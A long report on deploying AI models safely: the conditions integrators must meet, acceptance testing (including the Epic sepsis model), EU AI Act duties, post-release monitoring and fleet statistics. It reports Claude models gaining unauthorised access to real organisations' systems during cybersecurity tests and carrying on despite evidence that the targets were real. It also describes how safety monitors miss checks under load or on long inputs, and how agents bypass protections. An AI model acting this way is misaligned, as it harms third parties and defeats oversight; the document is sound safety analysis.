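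Human approval is the hardest of the five conditions to check, because the approval code shows only that someone clicked a button. Suppose the agent proposes a wrongful refund above $50 in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and staff reject 90% of them. Then 1 session in 10,000 ends in a wrongful payment, which just meets the claim if smaller refunds never go wrong. If staff get used to approving and reject only half, the rate rises to 5 in 10,000, although a person has approved every payment. The integrator could test staff by planting 29 wrongful refunds. If staff reject all 29, the integrator can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%.

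### How conditions fail

A developer may not realise that its results depend on a condition, and so never state it. Kimi K2's results on Moonshot's service, for example, depended partly on the Enforcer, and an integrator with only the model's weights and test scores would not have known to supply an equivalent. Integrators cannot verify some other conditions even when they are known, such as the numerical precision of a model they reach through a host's API.

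An integrator can also state a condition without enforcing it. Codewhale, a coding agent in Weng and colleagues' study, runs Python code from the model's reply without asking for approval or isolating it from the rest of the computer, although its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed". A condition that was true at launch can become false, as when Anthropic changed the rules for rerouting Claude Fable 5's requests.

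Integrators are less likely to meet every condition when the list is long. If 95% of integrators met each of the five conditions in the refund contract, independently of the others, only 77% would meet all five.

Weng and colleagues measured how well real agent software enforces the constraints it depends on. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model and act on the reply. For each call site, one AI agent, which couldn't see the code, worked out what the program should check, and another listed what the code did check. Human reviewers examined the results. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of call sites met all of theirs.

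A weak check can look much like a sound one. The research assistant STORM prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and answer "Yes." or "No." The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no", or a refusal to answer, as approval. Human reviewers often have no chance to catch such mistakes. Nearly half of the model outputs in the study could choose the program's next step or run as code, and 73% of those took effect without a person seeing them first.

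These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what each program needs, and a missing constraint doesn't always cause harm. Weng and colleagues therefore looked for missing constraints that could, and grouped them into 60 mechanisms. They triggered 38 of these in running software, and a small code change stopped all 38. Integrators could apparently fix many of these problems with little work once someone told them which check was missing.

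### When a condition was false: Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Omitting those safeguards is standard in such tests, but it is reasonable only if the model can't reach anything outside the test environment.

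The prompt stated that the test was isolated but couldn't enforce it. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run, and stopped the test if it connected, could have caught the fault. Without such a check, the condition could stay false for a long time before anyone noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July. The company found the fourth in August, although it had happened in January.

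Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

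A strict assume-guarantee contract is too lenient for a safety claim. It would count none of this against the models, because the assumption of isolation was false, but developers also need to know what a model does when a condition fails. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. In a simulated version that Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

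The refund contract has five conditions, each either true or false, so there are only 32 combinations to test. A developer could run all of them with simulated payments to see which failed conditions the agent handles safely, for instance by stopping when the policy is out of date. The developer could then tell integrators which conditions matter most.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But isolating them as intended would not have prevented every incident of this sort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

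### Acceptance testing and the Epic sepsis model

In acceptance testing, an integrator tests a product before relying on it. The integrator decides in advance what counts as a pass, checks the conditions of use, and tries the product on the integrator's own work without letting the results affect anyone. For example, a shop could have the refund agent propose refunds for a month while staff still make every decision, then compare the proposals with the staff's decisions. The shop should repeat the test when the model, tools or policy change.

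Hospitals have seen why this matters. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, sells a model that scores patients on their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is its AUROC (the same as the AUC that Ge and colleagues used), which here shows how well the scores rank patients who develop sepsis above those who don't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's first version.

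*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from a difference in definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals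 or patients. Epic's figures therefore depended on "sepsis" meaning the same thing at a hospital as in Epic's data, a condition the hospital could easily miss.

Results differed at other hospitals too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital could have used this pattern to anticipate poor performance, but would have needed its own data to know how poor.

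Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. It was better than the first version at every site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
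|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the software would not have revealed the mistake. The last row reflects another condition of use. During a patient's first hour, the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. The number of patients affected depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test.

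The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local training, because no site used the model without it. Clinicians at these hospitals also saw the alerts, and may have ordered tests and antibiotics that the researchers then counted as signs of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

A silent trial avoids this second problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, which stored its scores for almost six months without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With one of these definitions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a clinician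 had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspected sepsis. A hospital that wants early warnings would learn more from the lower figure.

### Who validates locally, and who can afford to

Many hospitals still skip this work. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey answered by 2,174 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, 65.6% had checked most or all of them for accuracy on local data, and 52.9% had checked for bias. Another group, 32.6% of those using predictive models, ran neither check on most of their models and didn't monitor most of them after deployment. Of these, 28% were already using generative AI in their health records. The hospitals reported on themselves, so the true rates of checking may be lower.

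Small hospitals may also have too few patients to recalibrate a model, meaning to adjust its scores to match the local risk. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) calculated how many cases each of three Tennessee hospitals would need to recalibrate a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The main urban hospital needed 14,224 and had 42,303. One of its two satellite hospitals needed 16,461 and had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 and had 905.

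Pooling the data didn't solve this, because the main hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the cases and the result mostly reflected its patients. Reusing the satellites' own cases to enlarge their samples worked at the larger satellite but not at the smaller one. The review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals also lack the technical infrastructure, dedicated staff and funding to validate AI.

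A small firm using a language model has a similar problem because, at 100 sessions a day, it would need about 300 days to collect the nearly 30,000 failure-free sessions that support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. But it can check the refund contract's tool list and spending limit with two short tests, however few customers it has. A small integrator can therefore check most of the conditions itself, but must rely on the developer for evidence that the guarantee follows from them.

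### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give integrators, which the Act calls downstream providers, enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include acceptable use policies, relevant software versions, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate the model. An integrator could use this to write part of the refund contract, but the annex doesn't require a list of safety conditions with a check for each. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

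Under Article 25, a firm takes on the legal duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital could take on these duties by turning a general chatbot into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified, for example in the conditions of use, that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that does so anyway can be left with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to meet them.

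Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that retrains a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few integrators would come near this threshold. A new prompt, tool or harness involves no training, so it doesn't count as modifying the model, even though a new harness sharply changed safety behaviour in Gringras's tests.

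The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to addressing the problem. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should match their evaluations to the expected context of use, including by using similar harnesses and tools. They should also consider integrations planned for the model and known integrations of similar models. These provisions support premise 4 as much as premise 5, and they can't cover integrations the developer doesn't know about.

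The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Lawmakers delayed the duties so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines first. Until the duties apply, integrators of high-risk systems depend more on contracts and on what developers choose to tell them. The Act's duties to monitor systems and report incidents concern the period after release.

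### Whether developers or integrators should carry the burden

The argument for putting the burden of testing on developers is that they can run an expensive test once for thousands of customers, and they know which configurations they have tried. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model. If each hospital had to establish the model's basic accuracy itself, they would repeat a great deal of work, and some would have too few patients to do it. Leaving the burden with integrators would also let a developer protect itself by listing conditions that hardly anyone can meet.

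However, many conditions concern facts that integrators control. Only the shop knows whether its staff read refund requests before approving them, and only the hospital knows how soon its laboratory returns a blood count. To check these things, a developer would need access to its customers' systems and private records. Integrators also choose an agent's permissions, which determine how much damage it can do. If they bore no responsibility, they would have less reason to keep those permissions tight.

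The evidence favours dividing the work by condition. Weng and colleagues found that small code changes closed the gaps they could exploit, but that the builders of popular agents had often left those gaps open. Developers, or the makers of agent frameworks, could write checks for such gaps once and distribute them with the model. Xiao and colleagues' contracts worked unchanged with different models that shared the same tools, so this is technically feasible for at least some rules. Integrators would then have to run the checks and test whatever depends on their own staff and data. If a developer can't provide a way to check a condition, it should count the sessions that might break that condition as untested when it calculates a failure rate.

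## Monitoring after release

Testing and conditions of use do not prevent every failure. Premise 6 is that someone notices the remaining failures and corrects them in time. This is much easier when a developer runs its own product than when thousands of other firms run products built on its model.

### Who can see a failure

Suppose the refund agent from the previous section pays $150 to someone who never bought anything. A developer that serves the model itself can store the prompt, the reply and the model's request to issue the refund, but has no record of whether the payment went through. The shop has the payment record but doesn't know whether the host changed its software that morning.

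| Who | Can usually record | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Prompts, replies, requested tool calls, software version | Permissions, final action, harm |
| Cloud host | Precision, engine version, server load, sometimes the text | Purpose of the product, final action, harm |
| Integrator | System prompt, tools, permissions, final action, complaints | Precision, routing, other integrators' experience |
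| Person running open weights privately | Everything on their own machine | Other users' experience |

In the last case the developer receives nothing and can't withdraw the weights, so premise 6 holds for those copies only if the person running the model notices and fixes the failure.

This division can hide the cause of a failure. In the invented five-setting failure, for example, the host sets the precision and the integrator sets the tools and permissions, so neither could find the full pattern in its own records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, describes the same problem across the industry. It also notes legal obstacles to combining the records, because activity logs may contain personal data and firms have often promised their business customers confidentiality.

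Even a single company can monitor some of its products more fully than others. For a February 2026 paper, Anthropic studied millions of interactions with agents. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, it could examine whole sessions in Claude Code, but only tool calls on its public API. The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concludes that effective oversight of agents will require new monitoring infrastructure. A firm whose tool runs inside another company's assistant sees even less. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) notes that the firm's server logs omit the user's original request and whatever the assistant does with the tool's output.

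Integrators could close some of these gaps with little extra work. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide has them attach an identifier for the end user to each request, and they could similarly attach a code for the agent's permissions.

A complete log can still be misleading. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with tools that returned faulty data without an error message. Without a guard, three frontier models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the faulty runs. The log of such a run would show a normal tool call and a confident answer. Telling the models to check the data cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but their accuracy on sound data fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. With a guard in the harness, at most 1.4% of answers were wrong, and accuracy on sound data was 98.1%.

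### How many sessions it takes to detect a failure

Let p be a configuration's failure rate, n the number of sessions, and s the detector's sensitivity, meaning the share of failures that it catches. The expected number of detections is

n × p × s

If p is 1 in 10,000 and s is 50%, one detection takes 20,000 sessions on average, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one detection takes about 60,000. A product with 50 sessions a day would need 400 days to reach 20,000 sessions and more than three years to reach 60,000. Its configuration would almost certainly have changed by then.

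If a monitor has sensitivity s, an average of 1/s failures occur up to and including the first one it detects. At 50% sensitivity, that is two. Rarer failures take longer to detect, but this average stays the same. More failures occur while engineers look for the cause. At 100,000 sessions a day, a failure that affects one session in 10,000 would occur ten times a day, and Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause of Claude Code's forgetfulness bug.

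False alarms make detection harder. Suppose the detector also flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it flags 50 of the 100 real failures and about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about 1 flag in 200 is real. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take about 500 hours. If reviewers read only a tenth of the flags, the effective sensitivity drops from 50% to 5%, and they confirm one real failure per 200,000 sessions on average.

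Counting flags without reading them doesn't help much, because doubling the true failure rate would add only about 50 flags, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 100.

The developer must also decide whether to pool configurations or track each one. Suppose there are 100 configurations with 10,000 sessions each, and reviewers have removed the false alarms. Sensitivity is 50%, and the normal failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

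| Expected detections | All normal | One configuration fails 20 times as often | All fail twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All configurations together | 50 | 59.5 | 100 |
| Each affected configuration | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |

The pooled total does not reveal the single bad configuration, because 60 is within the normal range. An analyst who tracked each configuration separately and investigated any with at least five detections would catch it 97% of the time, with less than a 2% chance of a false alarm when all is normal. But the same rule would detect a general decline only about 31% of the time, whereas the pooled total would make it obvious. A developer should therefore track both the total and the count for each configuration, which is possible only if its records include the configuration.

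### Recording settings and outcomes

A useful log entry records the model and software versions, precision, system prompt, tools, permissions and the outcome, which may not be known until much later. For example, if a shop's accountant reverses a refund after three weeks, the shop needs a session number on the payment to connect the reversal with the settings that produced the refund.

Such a log can reveal a failure that testing missed. If customers spread a million sessions evenly over the ten-factor space, a detector with 50% sensitivity would catch about 148 failures, 98 of them in the 1,024 bad configurations. Few of the 148 would have the same configuration, so tracking each configuration separately would reveal little. But two-thirds would share five settings that occur together in only 1 in 1,024 sessions. An analyst who compared the failures with ordinary sessions would find that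 pattern quickly.

Logs should also record what triggered a safeguard. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a commercial assistant that falls back to a cautious reply when something goes wrong and logs the trigger each time. The logs separate infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action, because different teams have to fix them.

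### Analysing conversations without reading them

Companies cannot read millions of conversations, and users would object if they did. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's way round this:

1. A language model describes each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, then groups them into clusters.
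3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

Clio correctly categorised 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so expense is hardly an obstacle.

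The third step, which discards small clusters, is a bigger obstacle to finding rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, Clio would discard a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, because a run of 100,000 would contain only about ten cases, even if they all fell into the same cluster. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size limit and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. It ran Clio this way after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, to look for risks that nobody had predicted. Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and does not observe what happens outside the conversation.

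Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies with it. One of them, the evaluation group METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The pilot included only consumer plans, so it had no data from the API, where most outside integrations run.

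Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, attackers inserted their own conversations and got information about a target user's conversation into the summaries. *Urania* (2025) guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published results. It does this partly by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. But *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that *Urania* left protecting people with many conversations to future work.

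### Classifiers, canaries and staged release

A classifier on live traffic scores each request or reply as it happens, so it can block a harmful answer as well as report it. Its sensitivity may vary widely by subject. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare Anthropic's classifiers with a second model's judgements. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, but 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Not every conversation in those clusters broke the rules, so the percentages are only a rough guide to sensitivity. Still, an overall sensitivity figure may not apply to a particular integrator's product.

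A canary test sends a fixed set of requests through the live service at regular intervals and checks the answers. It uses no customer data, and because the requests never change, a sudden change in the answers suggests that the service has changed. A tester can also include requests that should trigger an alarm, to measure the monitor's sensitivity. But canary tests cover only the configurations the tester sends them through.

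Staged release limits how many people a bad update affects. Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and a new version fails once in 1,000. If the developer gives it to 1% of users, ten sessions fail on the first day, compared with 1,000 if everyone had received it. A detector with 50% sensitivity catches about five of the ten, and the developer can then return to the old version (a rollback).

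The 1% stage would have to last six days to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. A configuration with 1,000 sessions a day would contribute only about ten a day to that stage, so problems specific to it would probably appear only after full release. The developer could choose the first group to include every host and tool set, or start with agents that have read-only permission. Rollback restores the software but doesn't recover refunds or remove false entries from an agent's memory.

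### User reports and incident databases

Users sometimes notice what automatic monitoring misses, as they did during Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025. AI in Testing Daily recommends a feedback command that, with the user's approval, combines the local chat history with the server logs. The tool maker then gets the complete session, including the parts that only the user's assistant had stored.

Public databases collect incidents from many companies. Rao and colleagues name three, from the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT. Each uses its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that the records depend heavily on news coverage. An integrator can learn from these databases about a failure it hadn't considered, but it can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. News reports also rarely give the precision or permissions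 involved, so an integrator may be unable to tell whether its own product is at risk.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor is part of the configuration. Many monitors are language models, so premises 1 and 2 apply to them too. For instance, the monitor in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is a 30-billion-parameter model that runs at 8-bit precision on vLLM. A host could misconfigure this monitor, just like the model it protects.

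Heavy traffic can make a monitor miss safety checks. *Project Iris*, which the SGLang inference engine team and the company Reflection AI published on the LMSYS blog on 30 November 2026, includes load tests. According to AI in Testing Daily, the server's standard memory clean-up dropped 18.38% of safety checks with 64 users at once. With protected memory, the server missed no checks while producing 59.95 million tokens over six hours. The fault was avoidable, but a developer testing the monitor with one user at a time would not have found it.

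If the drops were random, losing 18% of checks would only raise the average wait for a detection from 20,000 sessions to about 24,500. But the drops come when the server is busy, so a failure that also depends on heavy load would occur just when the monitor was least reliable. An attacker could create that load deliberately. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a practitioner's article, warns that teams often give the monitor much less capacity than the main model, so it becomes overloaded first.

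Guardrail models also miss more unsafe content in long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them on inputs from about 250 to 32,000 tokens and found that the share of unsafe content they caught fell by more than 50% on average as inputs got longer, because the harmful passage made up a smaller part of the text. An agent that reads long documents may therefore need a separate sensitivity estimate. If s falls from 50% to 25%, the average wait doubles to 40,000 sessions.

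Some products also check too few places. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, documents a guardrail service that accepts checks on input and output but rejects any policy that adds a check on tool output.

When a check times out, the product can either continue without it (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Failing open keeps customers happy but removes the protection, possibly without anyone noticing. An agent can also bypass the protection while looking for a way around the fault. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), the first three calls to a protective service failed while agents worked through 12 kinds of task. With no added defence, Qwen Plus lost the protection 75.0% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.2%. But failing closed doesn't have to mean losing much work. A defence called Block let DeepSeek Flash finish 28 of 36 runs with protection intact, and one called Recover let it finish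 all 35.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents. Under Article 73, the provider must generally report such an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. In practice, these duties begin with the delayed high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

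Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty covers incidents the developer finds out about, and integrators outside the high-risk categories have no matching duty to report incidents to the developer.

US rules for medical devices are older than the AI Act's and in one respect broader. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, and hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would probably cause death or serious injury were it to happen again. The AI Act leaves out these near misses, which are often the best early warning, because its definition of a serious incident requires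 actual harm. But reporting under the US rules still depends on someone suspecting the device. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who then dies, the death may look like an ordinary case of sepsis. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

NIST's report, which creates no duties, sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people, and lists unsolved problems in each. Workshop participants said it was unclear what to monitor, how to respond to an anomaly, and where to report a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw.

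### How much data developers should collect

Collecting more records speeds up detection. A small integrator may wait years for its first detection, while a developer that combined records from a thousand similar integrators could have one within days. Combined records would also be the only way to link a host's precision with an integrator's permissions.

But those records may include medical questions, unpublished code or a company's plans, and a central store of them would be a target for thieves. Customers who pay for confidentiality would have good reason to refuse to share them. Tamkin and colleagues exclude organisations with zero-retention agreements even from safety investigations, so requiring every customer to share its conversations would probably drive away some of those with the most sensitive uses.

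The developer could get much of the benefit without seeing the conversations. Each integrator could review its own flags and send the developer monthly counts of sessions and confirmed failures for each configuration. Differential privacy could protect these counts with little loss of accuracy. A common setting adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so ten failures would still stand out in a configuration that normally has none or one. A single failure would be hidden, as it would be under any method that conceals the effect of one conversation. Integrators would therefore need a separate way to report individual serious incidents, with the customer's permission if the report includes text.

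Failure counts also depend on how carefully each integrator checks, since a firm that reviews nothing will report no failures. The developer should ask each firm how many flags it reviewed and how many planted failures it caught. If a firm reports zero failures without these figures, the developer should treat the zero as missing data.

### When correction comes too late

Even excellent monitoring can't prevent the first failure, which might release a dangerous design or delete a hospital's only copy of its records.

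A data leak is a typical irreversible failure. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. The server's cache stores intermediate results from customers' text, and the bug exposed parts of it across separate requests. Cloudflare could fix the software, but if one customer's information had reached another, a rollback would not have made it private again.

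Integrators can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. If the shop holds refunds for 24 hours, an accountant or a slower, more sensitive monitor can cancel a wrongful one before the money leaves. An agent can move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. The monitor has to finish before the delay ends, and the action must wait if the monitor fails. For actions that cannot be delayed or undone, the developer should base a safety claim on limiting the agent's permissions and not count monitoring that would detect the failure only afterwards.

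## When experience across a fleet counts as evidence

Monitoring also records the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A fleet, meaning all running copies of one model across all integrators, builds up this record far faster than a test laboratory can. Premise 7 is that experience in some configurations counts as evidence about others. If so, an integrator with ten sessions of its own could rely partly on the million sessions run by other integrators.

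### What a failure-free record can support

Suppose sessions are independent and each fails with probability p. The chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

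A thousand sessions without a failure therefore support a claim of at most 3 failures per 1,000 sessions. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have had more than 30 patients.

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release.

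### Ten thousand configurations, most of them rare

Suppose a developer's customers run a million sessions in 10,000 configurations without a failure. The 100 most popular configurations account for 90% of the sessions, and the other 9,900 have about ten sessions each.

| Record | Clean sessions | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All configurations together | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| All rare configurations together | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
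| One popular configuration | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| One rare configuration | 10 | 26% |

The last row uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), because 3/n is inaccurate for so few sessions.

The limits of 3 in a million and 26% are compatible. A rare configuration that failed 26% of the time would add only 2.6 failures per million sessions to the average. The developer's claim about the average could therefore be true even if one customer's product failed about a quarter of the time.

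The pooled record limits how many configurations can be bad, but it doesn't show which ones are. With 95% confidence, the sum of each configuration's failure rate times its number of sessions is at most about 3. That allows for one rare configuration that fails 26% of the time, about 30 that fail 1% of the time, or 300 that fail once in 1,000 sessions.

If an integrator has no advance reason to expect its configuration to differ from the other rare ones, the configuration is exchangeable with them, and the integrator can treat it as a random draw from the 9,900. The chance that its next session fails is then at most about 3 in 100,000. But if the draw was unlucky, the same configuration will keep failing. The pooled limit applies to a configuration's own long-run rate only if all the configurations have nearly the same failure rate, which is a much stronger assumption than exchangeability.

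Rare configurations are unlikely to be exchangeable with popular ones. Developers test popular set-ups more and fix their bugs sooner, and a configuration may be rare because it combines unusual tools and permissions. An integrator's knowledge of its own product can also rule out exchangeability. For example, an agent with administrator rights isn't exchangeable with read-only agents, even if both are rare. Hierarchical estimation still assumes exchangeability within each group of configurations, so it can't remove the problem.

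For similar reasons, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim should name the users, conditions and model version it covers. In an evaluation Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would get about 87% right for a customer whose questions were 90% like the first set and 10% like the second, and about 59% for a customer with the opposite mix. Zhao's example of a suitable claim is that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of one company's billing-dispute conversations, with 95% confidence. If the conversations were independent, 119 without a serious failure would be enough to support this claim. A single integrator could often collect that many, but not enough to support a claim a thousand times stricter.

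### When copies fail together

The 3/n rule assumes independent sessions, but sessions in one configuration share a prompt, tools and often users. Statisticians describe the resemblance by an intra-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if sessions in the same configuration are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m sessions in each configuration, n sessions carry about as much information as

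n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If customers run a million sessions, 1,000 in each configuration, and ρ is 0.01, the divisor is 10.99. The million sessions are worth about 91,000, and the pooled limit rises from 3 to about 33 per million. Running more sessions in the same 1,000 configurations would hardly help, because the total can never be worth more than 1,000 ÷ 0.01, or 100,000. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide here. A record without failures also gives the developer no way to estimate ρ.

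Even a small doubt about whether outcomes are independent can eventually outweigh a long record of clean operation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the worst-case confidence an assessor could have in a car's safety monitor. When they allowed for some chance that outcomes depend on earlier ones, this confidence rose at first as clean results accumulated, then fell towards zero, because a very long clean run might only mean that the car has spent a long time in easy conditions.

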